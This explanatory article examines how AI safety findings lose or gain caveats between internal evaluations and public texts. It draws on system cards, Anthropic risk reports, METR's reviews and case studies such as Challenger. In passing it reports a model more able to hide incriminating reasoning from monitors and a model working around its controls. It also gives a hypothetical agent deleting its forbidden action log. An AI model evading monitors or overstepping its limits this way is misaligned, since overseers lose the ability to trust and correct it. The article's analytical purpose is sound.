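# How safety findings change between researchers and public statements

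## What carries a safety finding to the public, and who edits it?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, usually before release, and publish part of what they learn. Hardly anyone outside the company sees the tests themselves. The public reads a system card (the technical document published with a model to report its tests and risks), a launch announcement, or a news story based on one of them. The researchers who ran a test and their managers may cut or reword the result before it reaches the public, and often lawyers, communications staff and executives may too. Some of that editing hides or exaggerates a danger, but much of it just makes a technical result readable.

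### What a complete finding contains

A safety evaluation, in the broad sense, is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, distinguishes the two. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it, with tools and repeated attempts. A safety evaluation in the narrower sense measures how the system behaves when someone asks for harmful help or tries to bypass a safeguard. The difference matters because a model may contain extensive virology knowledge while the product built on it refuses to share any.

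The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes two ways of measuring a model's capability. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold, the level of capability at which the policy requires further action. If the committee in charge wants more evidence, specialists do slower work, such as attacking the model or running laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any one result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better techniques may later draw out more.

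A safety finding includes the test result, its margin of error, the version of the model tested, the test conditions and the number of runs. It also includes any stated limits, such as a small sample, an untested condition or a doubt about the method.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a finding that a summary could distort by leaving out details. Both are the same model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which only vetted customers can use. Specialists in chemical and biological defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. Most participants used an earlier snapshot (a copy saved partway through training) without the usual safeguards.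 Anthropic concluded that no expert had yet scored a model at the level of a world-leading specialist. Leaving out the third chemist's score would make the result sound more settled than it is, and readers who weren't told about the snapshot might suppose that the public product gives this kind of help.

### The documents and their readers

A finding usually appears first in an internal memo or report, which the testers write for people who already know the test. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff compile the scores, and any observations that should affect how people interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing. The group also makes recommendations about safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision on them. Other employees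 may ask for a summary, so a shortened version can exist before anything leaves the company. These steps may have changed since then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way.

Outsiders normally first see a safety finding in a system card. System cards descend from the model cards that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which were to be "short (one to two page) records" that developers published with their models. Each card would give the model version, its intended uses, the test data and measures, and a list of caveats. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted results broken down by groups such as age, race and sex, and they wrote example cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Some companies still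 use the name "model card", but the documents are now much longer. The card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs to 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review whose author admits to skipping parts of the card.

Researchers supply most of a system card's contents, and they write for many kinds of reader. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, counts users, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists and business customers among them. A card that satisfies safety researchers will be too hard for most of the others to follow, which is one reason long cards open with an executive summary.

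A risk report is broader and appears on its own schedule. A company uses it to argue how dangerous its models are, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months; the August 2026 edition had 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The card for a new model then explains whether that model changes the overall assessment. The natural audience is regulators, outside safety researchers and the company's own board.

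Product and communications staff usually write launch announcements for customers, and lawyers and executives usually approve them. The Filipino version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement introduces the model as the smartest and most aligned in the world (an aligned model behaves as its makers intend), then immediately lists scores of 98%, 99% and 100% on three benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from the same launch, sits between the announcement and the full card. In the fifth of its seven points, OpenAI reports an unfavourable finding, that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its own written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, so monitors that read the reasoning are easier to evade. OpenAI also explains that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

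Communications staff write short press releases for journalists, who may copy the first paragraph and little else. Lawyers and finance staff write securities filings for investors and the financial regulator, and outside counsel and auditors check them. A misleading statement in a filing can bring a lawsuit, so filings tend to list what might go wrong in general terms and seldom report a test result in detail.

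### The chain of reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, describes how it reviews a risk report. Company experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also consults trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two approve the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report and the internal comments afterwards.

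The board and the trust must themselves approve the report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The risk analysis in a system card has a shorter review process. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

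No lawyer or press officer appears in any of these steps. Lawyers very probably read the text anyway, because Anthropic's stated grounds for redacting information from the public version include legal obligations and trade secrets. The other two grounds are public safety and personal privacy. The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, but a disclosure can contain little detail. For example, the table of contents of its February 2026 Risk Report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]".

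Review can also improve a document. Anthropic sent the main draft of its *2025 pilot risk report* to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an outside evaluator (an organisation outside a company that tests its models or checks its safety claims). Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate and edited the draft further in response to their reviews.

### What can happen to a result on the way

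To make the kinds of change easier to tell apart, suppose researchers give an early version of an AI agent 200 coding tasks and forbid it to touch the log of its own actions. The agent deletes the log in 12 trials, or 6%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. Nine of the 12 deletions happen in the 50 trials where the agent is short of time. Across all the trials, the agent takes 20,000 separate actions. Nobody has repeated the test on the version that customers will use.

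| Change | What the public text becomes | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Compression: shortening that loses detail, whatever the intention | "In testing, the agent deleted its log in 6% of trials." | Cannot tell that the version was early, the sample small, or the failures bunched under time pressure |
| Softening: wording that sounds less serious or less certain than the evidence | "An early version occasionally had trouble preserving logs." | Takes a forbidden act for a technical glitch |
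| Reframing: the same facts with a new comparison, denominator or context | "The agent left its log intact in 99.94% of its actions." | Sees a tiny rate, though one trial in 17 ended in a deletion |
| Omission: leaving out the result, or a part that it needs, without a mark | The card covers other tests only | Does not know that there is anything to ask about |
| Redaction: removing specific information, marked or unmarked | "In [redacted] of 200 trials, the agent deleted its log." | If the gap is marked, can at least ask what filled it |
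| Delay: publishing after the decision that the result bears on | The full finding, four months after release | Learns everything, too late to use it |
| Amplification: wording more alarming or more general than the evidence | "AI destroys the evidence to escape its makers." | Reads a motive, and a general habit, into 12 failures of a test version |

Samadi describes a case of compression in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI tested how well the model could persuade people and summarized the result on the scorecard as "Medium" risk. The text results had only marginally crossed the threshold from low to medium, and the voice results had stayed below it. OpenAI printed these details beside the label, but they are lost if a reader repeats only the label.

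Shortening can also make a model sound more dangerous. In the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", which means it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Thirteen pages later, the company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold, and that as a precaution it had treated earlier models as passing it. The summary does mention "some uncertainty", but someone who read only the summary would probably mistake a precautionary judgment for a measured result. Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to overstate this danger, so haste or the need for a short sentence seems a more likely cause than intent.

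A percentage without its total can mislead readers, even when the writer means well. The same summary puts certain cases of Mythos 5.1 working around its controls at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response from the model). The figure may be fair, but without the total number of monitored completions, a reader cannot tell whether it represents a handful of cases or thousands.

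Waiting to publish a safety finding can make it more certain, but the public gets the warning later. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model met the threshold. Waiting those three weeks for a firmer finding would have been defensible if nobody had to make a decision in the meantime.

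### When a shorter version is faithful

A difference between the internal and public texts does not prove wrongdoing. No system card could reproduce the whole internal record, as Samadi points out, and some of that record would help people who want to build weapons. Companies also change texts to correct them. Two days after release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 had a dated list of corrections, including fixes to several charts that had used the name Mythos instead of Fable.

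Anyone who summarizes a report has to choose what to emphasize, and honest people choose differently. Most coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led with the company raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, judged the disabled filters, which the report also disclosed, to be more serious.

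A public text is fair if its readers would reach the same judgement as readers of the full finding about how serious the problem is, how sure anyone can be of it, and which model it concerns. Anthropic applies a similar standard to its risk reports. It considers a report "significantly redacted" if it lacks information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important, so that a public reader "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This standard is easier to satisfy because it requires only that readers can assess the conclusions, and the company's own officers, board and trust decide whether a report satisfies it. A report that they deem significantly redacted must go to an outside reviewer only if it also covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, calls a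 very high bar.

The invented finding can be shortened a good deal and still pass this test. "In 200 trials of an early version, the agent deleted its log 12 times, mostly when short of time; we have not retested the release version" omits the margin of error and the count of actions, but a reader would still believe roughly what the researchers believe. The sentence about 99.94% of actions fails the test, although it is just as accurate.

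## What changes when private and public versions can be compared?

Outsiders usually see only the public text, so they can rarely check whether it leaves the same impression as the finding behind it. Two of Anthropic's findings are exceptions. In 2026 the company showed the outside evaluator METR private material behind its February and August risk reports, and METR published its opinion of the public wording.

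Both findings concern automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries that AI models could take over so much technical work, especially building better AI, that progress speeds up sharply. A sudden jump could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the models also had dangerous goals, they could cause a catastrophe themselves.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

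Anthropic rated this danger "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. Most of the company's automated tests of the relevant skills had become too easy to be very informative. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at the company). Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

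Five of the sixteen chose a different answer. Anthropic sent those five direct messages asking what they had meant, and didn't go back to the other eleven. It disclosed the five answers in the model's system card. It said that some of the five had been predicting something other than the defined threshold, and that the others had become more pessimistic about the model after reconsidering. In the risk report, it wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

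Anthropic later told METR that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that a missing answer is not a "no" and proposed a more accurate sentence.

| Stage | State of the finding |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 of 16 staff answer "unlikely"; 5 answer something else |
| After the follow-up messages | 15 put the chance below 50%; 1 has not directly answered |
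| February risk report | None of the participants believed that the model met the threshold |
| METR's replacement | "One participant did not directly answer the question"; the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50% |

METR's version corrects the count, which was missing one respondent, and restores the words "below 50%" and "after follow-up". The restored words matter more to a reader than the corrected count.

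Suppose all sixteen staff had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months. Each would have ticked the lowest box, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. Their answers and the published sentence could also have been the same if all sixteen had put the chance at 1%. The word "believed" makes this problem harder to notice because it turns a probability into a yes or a no. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

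Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low depended mainly on ruling out this capability, so a survey that could not rule it out left a gap in the argument. A 40% chance of the capability would still not mean a 40% chance of catastrophe, because the model would also have to speed up research a great deal, and something would then have to go badly wrong.

The follow-up messages had a different weakness because Anthropic checked only the five worrying answers, so the number of worried staff could fall but not rise. Checking a surprising answer is reasonable, and some of the five may well have misunderstood a technical definition. But some of the eleven may have misunderstood it too, for example by imagining a harder test than Anthropic intended. METR also thought people might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, though it had seen only summaries of the messages and had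 no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

The survey's wording may have influenced the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and according to its opening line, staff's answers would help to rule ASL-4, a stricter tier of safeguards, in or out. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this framing and the small sample minor problems. The sample still limits what anyone can conclude, because even if Anthropic had drawn sixteen names at random, a view held by one employee in six would have been missed about one time in twenty. METR was more concerned that people may be bad at this kind of estimate. Its randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work.

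Two smaller changes of wording also made the model sound less capable. Staff had considered "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic dropped that word in the risk report, so the result seemed to cover larger improvements too. In the body of the report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating R&D, but in the executive summary it called the model "far from" that point, which is a stronger claim. METR raised the first of these changes but not the second. It found the summaries of the survey and of Anthropic's internal monitoring generally consistent with what the company had told it privately, and it didn't accuse Anthropic of misleading anyone.

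METR also agreed that the risk was very low. In its original review, METR called the handling of the missing answer a "significant issue", its term for a problem that adds real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the main conclusion. It thought the evidence in the report was inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on that evidence alone. It agreed because it had tested the model itself, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science.

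Anthropic seems to have accepted some of the criticism. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the second, it withdrew its objections about the missing answer and the word "modest", but kept the one about the 50% option. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever amended the report. On the page introducing both reviews, METR (2026) still describes the revision as expected and recommends that readers use the original review. METR published the reviews on 8 May, about three months after the report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the reviews covered.

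### The August 2026 risk report

One of METR's objections was that progress could speed up enormously even if models cannot fully automate research, since they might run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only choose the direction. A better survey would not have answered this objection.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for this kind of partial speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

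In the public version of its August report, Anthropic placed itself below the threshold. It said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

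The public sentence was true of the central estimate, 1.97, but that is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If the estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be just under half. Anthropic leaned towards thinking the estimate was too high, so it would have put the chance somewhat lower. Someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have assumed that the company had ruled out a factor of 2, so this is a case of softening.

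Anthropic might have preferred the firmer wording because it thought its own estimate was probably too high, and because competitors could learn from an exact figure how fast it is improving. Neither reason fully explains the choice, since Anthropic could have told the public that it might already have passed a factor of two without revealing an exact figure or its method.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models the report covered, those that existed on 15 July, posed a low catastrophic risk. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. The public and private versions therefore lead to different views of the threshold, though not of the danger. This difference matters even when the risk is low, because an early warning is useful only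 if it comes before the risk is high.

Anthropic published its report in mid-August and METR published its review on 5 November, so for about twelve weeks outsiders had only the firmer wording. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not and thought it should next time.

### METR's estimate in November

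By then METR had made its own estimate. From August to October its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as the review of the August report.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that can be checked. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

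The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025, and the result depended a good deal on how it analyzed them.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
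| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other assumptions |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with models from all developers included |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

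News coverage left out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News, summarizing an Associated Press story in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary gave no range, didn't mention well-specified tasks, and replaced METR's baseline of a year and a half with one year.

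### What the factor of two refers to

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it said this figure was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% figure matters when comparing METR's estimate with Anthropic's statement in August. If progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be at 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A company could therefore truthfully say both that its progress had doubled and that AI had not yet made it twice as fast. This only partly defends Anthropic, because it had privately thought it plausible that it exceeded the same factor of two.

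Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number in informal emoji polls on Slack, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, shows how both numbers could be right. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow four to nine times for output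 to grow two to three times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner.

A company in this position could publish 12 for the speed of its researchers, 2 for the speed of its progress, or 1.7 for the part of that speed due to AI. The company could publish any of these honestly, but a reader who didn't know what the figure measured could easily misjudge how close the company was to a threshold of 2.

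### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for thinking AI was causing most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

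METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but not what it showed. METR wrote that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

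This argument is serious because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help every other company trying to do the same, and anyone who fears the race between them has a reason to keep it private. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep it private, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. METR saw the material, but according to Brinsa it recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

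An earlier review gives the explanation some support. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR, using the internal version. Anthropic could have redacted any of the review or blocked it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to hide embarrassing findings, it would have had good reason to cut a review of how its models misbehave. The comparison is weak, though, because this review was much lighter and probably contained fewer trade secrets.

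The redactions may also have made the public case for acceleration look weaker than the private one. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the published index is only the part of the argument it was allowed to make, and that the unpublished evidence is stronger. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

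Even with the redactions, METR's analysis included scores for unreleased models, which Anthropic could have kept private. Those scores make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue this from the released models alone. He would have preferred fewer redactions but praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and said he would accept them if they were necessary to get the report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed the redactions among the study's important limitations but still found its central result significant.

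Anthropic had also spoken publicly about acceleration in general. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. Both comparisons with the private record are possible because the company opened its files. A company that kept its drafts private would have had no such discrepancies to explain, so these two cases are not evidence that Anthropic edits its findings more heavily than its competitors do.

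### The same threshold in a securities filing

Anthropic also described the threshold to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. A company submits this form to the US financial regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Cotra wrote on 6 November that, earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thought, based on the policy and the public version of METR's study, that Anthropic had already crossed it.

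Anthropic had also published other estimates of its progress. About six weeks before METR's study appeared, according to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for one of its Haiku models put the figure at about 1.7. "Not yet by a factor of 2" sets an upper limit, "at least 1.5" sets a lower one, and "may imminently meet" is a forecast. A true figure of 1.97 would fit all three, but someone who read only the Opus card would have thought Anthropic much further from the threshold than someone who read only the S-1 would have.

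Some of the change between August and November probably reflects real progress. The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, while METR's estimate was for October, when Anthropic had newer models. The audience had also changed, and the risk of a lawsuit gives lawyers a reason to mention a threshold that the company might soon cross.

The policy's wording also left room for judgement. Since July it had covered expectations as well as observations, so even in August Anthropic could have met the threshold by expecting its progress to double. Privately, the company thought only that doubling was plausible, which is weaker than expecting it, so it could reasonably have decided that it had not yet met the threshold. But Anthropic left the word "plausible" out of the public report, so outsiders could not tell that the decision had been close.

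## Why do findings lose their caveats inside organisations?

The word "plausible" disappeared between Anthropic's private and public reports, but comparing them doesn't show why. Someone may have wanted the company to seem further from its threshold, or may only have wanted a shorter sentence. Outsiders rarely have the drafts that would show which, but researchers have studied for decades how organisations lose track of their own doubts. Most of this research is older than the AI industry, and much of it describes doubts that were lost unintentionally.

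### Passing on the conclusion without the evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), the management theorists James March and Herbert Simon gave perhaps the simplest explanation, which they called "uncertainty absorption". People draw an inference from a body of evidence, then pass on the inference instead of the evidence. Only the person who drew the inference has to deal with the doubt, because what they pass on looks like a fact.

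The invented agent deleted its log in 12 of 200 trials. A tester tells her team lead that the agent sometimes deletes its log when it is short of time. The lead has nine other results to report, so he tells the head of safety that log-keeping is a known weakness with a low failure rate. The head of safety tells the chief executive that the tests found no reason to delay the launch. All three draw reasonable conclusions from what they know. But the chief executive doesn't know that the true rate could be 10%, or that nobody has tested the release version, and has no reason to ask.

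March and Simon pointed out that someone who receives only the inference, without the evidence, can't check it and has to judge it by how much they trust the sender. They expected people to summarise more, and closer to the source, when the evidence is complex and the organisation lacks a shared vocabulary for it. AI safety testing fits both conditions quite well. Large organisations can't do without such summaries, because an executive who read every team's raw results would have no time left to make decisions.

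Their account is a theory, and they didn't measure how much doubt disappears at each step. It also doesn't predict whether the lost details will make a finding sound more or less alarming. A hurried lead could just as easily drop a reassuring detail, such as the agent's access to tools no customer will get.

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 shows how people can overlook a caveat even when it is written down. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model based on tests with much smaller pieces. Their slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meaning that the model tended to overestimate damage. In small type at the bottom, they noted that the real piece had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests,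 which made it about 640 times as large.

A manager then summarized the analysis aloud for the team running the mission. The foam had broken open the front edge of the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized the slide in its 2003 report and wrote that as information moves up a hierarchy, "key explanations and supporting information is filtered out". It thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realizing that lives were at risk.

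A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and several managers already regarded these strikes as a maintenance problem.

### Getting used to a warning

NASA had already lost the shuttle *Challenger* after growing used to a fault. In January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and seven people died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch for about ten years and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996.

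The joints had rubber seals called O-rings, which hot gas should never have reached under the original design. In 1981 engineers found that gas had damaged one. They studied the damage, concluded that it was limited and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and classed the risk as acceptable. When they found more damage later, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that NASA kept making fixes and, because the shuttle kept returning, came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". A caveat can be lost this way without anyone deleting it, because people stop thinking of it as a caveat.

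Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides up its work keeps people from knowing what their colleagues know. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and presenters had less time and fewer charts at each higher level. In 1985 the managers of the booster programme placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the two most senior shuttle officials had known about neither the restriction nor the waivers. Some of the secrecy may have been deliberate. AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, mentions a tendency towards secrecy within departments and a culture in which people explained away unwelcome test results.

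Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes a telephone conference about the cold, which 34 people in three places joined on the evening before the launch. The forecast was 22°F (−5.5°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. They had few data points, and one of the damaged seals in their charts came from a warm day. NASA managers challenged the argument. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and withdrew the advice. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

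Press coverage and the commission mostly attributed the Challenger launch to managers under schedule pressure who knowingly overrode their engineers. Vaughan rejected that account after working through the documents, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Before her book, many social scientists favoured groupthink as the explanation, in which members of a close team put harmony first and censor their own doubts. Astronomy magazine notes that the engineers who objected worked for an outside firm, which made them easier to stereotype.

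Vaughan's account seems stronger for the years before the accident than for the last evening. During the private discussion that evening, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The remark implies that the executive knew the engineering and management judgements would differ.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a much larger disagreement about the shuttle as a whole. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

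Feynman's figures from NASA show that an organisation can hold two estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand for years without anyone having to reconcile them. He didn't trace where the managers' figure came from, so his figures don't show that a number changed as it moved up through NASA.

### Keeping quiet about bad news

Uncertainty absorption and structural secrecy could remove good news as well as bad. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied one reason why bad news might be lost more often. In an experiment published in 1970, participants learned that another participant should phone home for news that was either very good or very bad. They were more willing to tell that person which kind it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they tried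 to rule out other motives, including a history between the two people and any obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

The effect also appears when the messenger will never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Strangers forwarded more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid.

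People may withhold bad news to protect their own image or to spare the recipient. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 participants were more reluctant to give bad news, whether the recipient had contacted them in person, by text or by email. The researchers thought this fitted a private fear of causing distress better than a worry about appearances.

These experiments mostly involved people with no power over each other. An employee who tells a vice president that a model failed a test two weeks before launch has more to lose than they did, and may be reporting on her own team's work. The effect is probably stronger in a company, though none of these experiments measured that. Tesser and Rosen reported in 1975 that people share bad news more readily with bystanders than with the person it concerns. If that holds at work, many researchers could know about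 a worrying result long before anyone tells the executive who has to act on it.

### When retelling makes a risk sound worse

Bad news doesn't always shrink as it spreads. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people pass on information about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent. They set up 15 chains, most with about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of triclosan, then discussed triclosan freely with the second person. The second talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations, identified 61 pieces of information, and tracked each one down the chains.

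In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 survived the next retelling and 3 reached the end, all distorted. Later speakers added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. Facts about side effects survived no better than personal anecdotes. The chains also ended up focusing on different topics, with one focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

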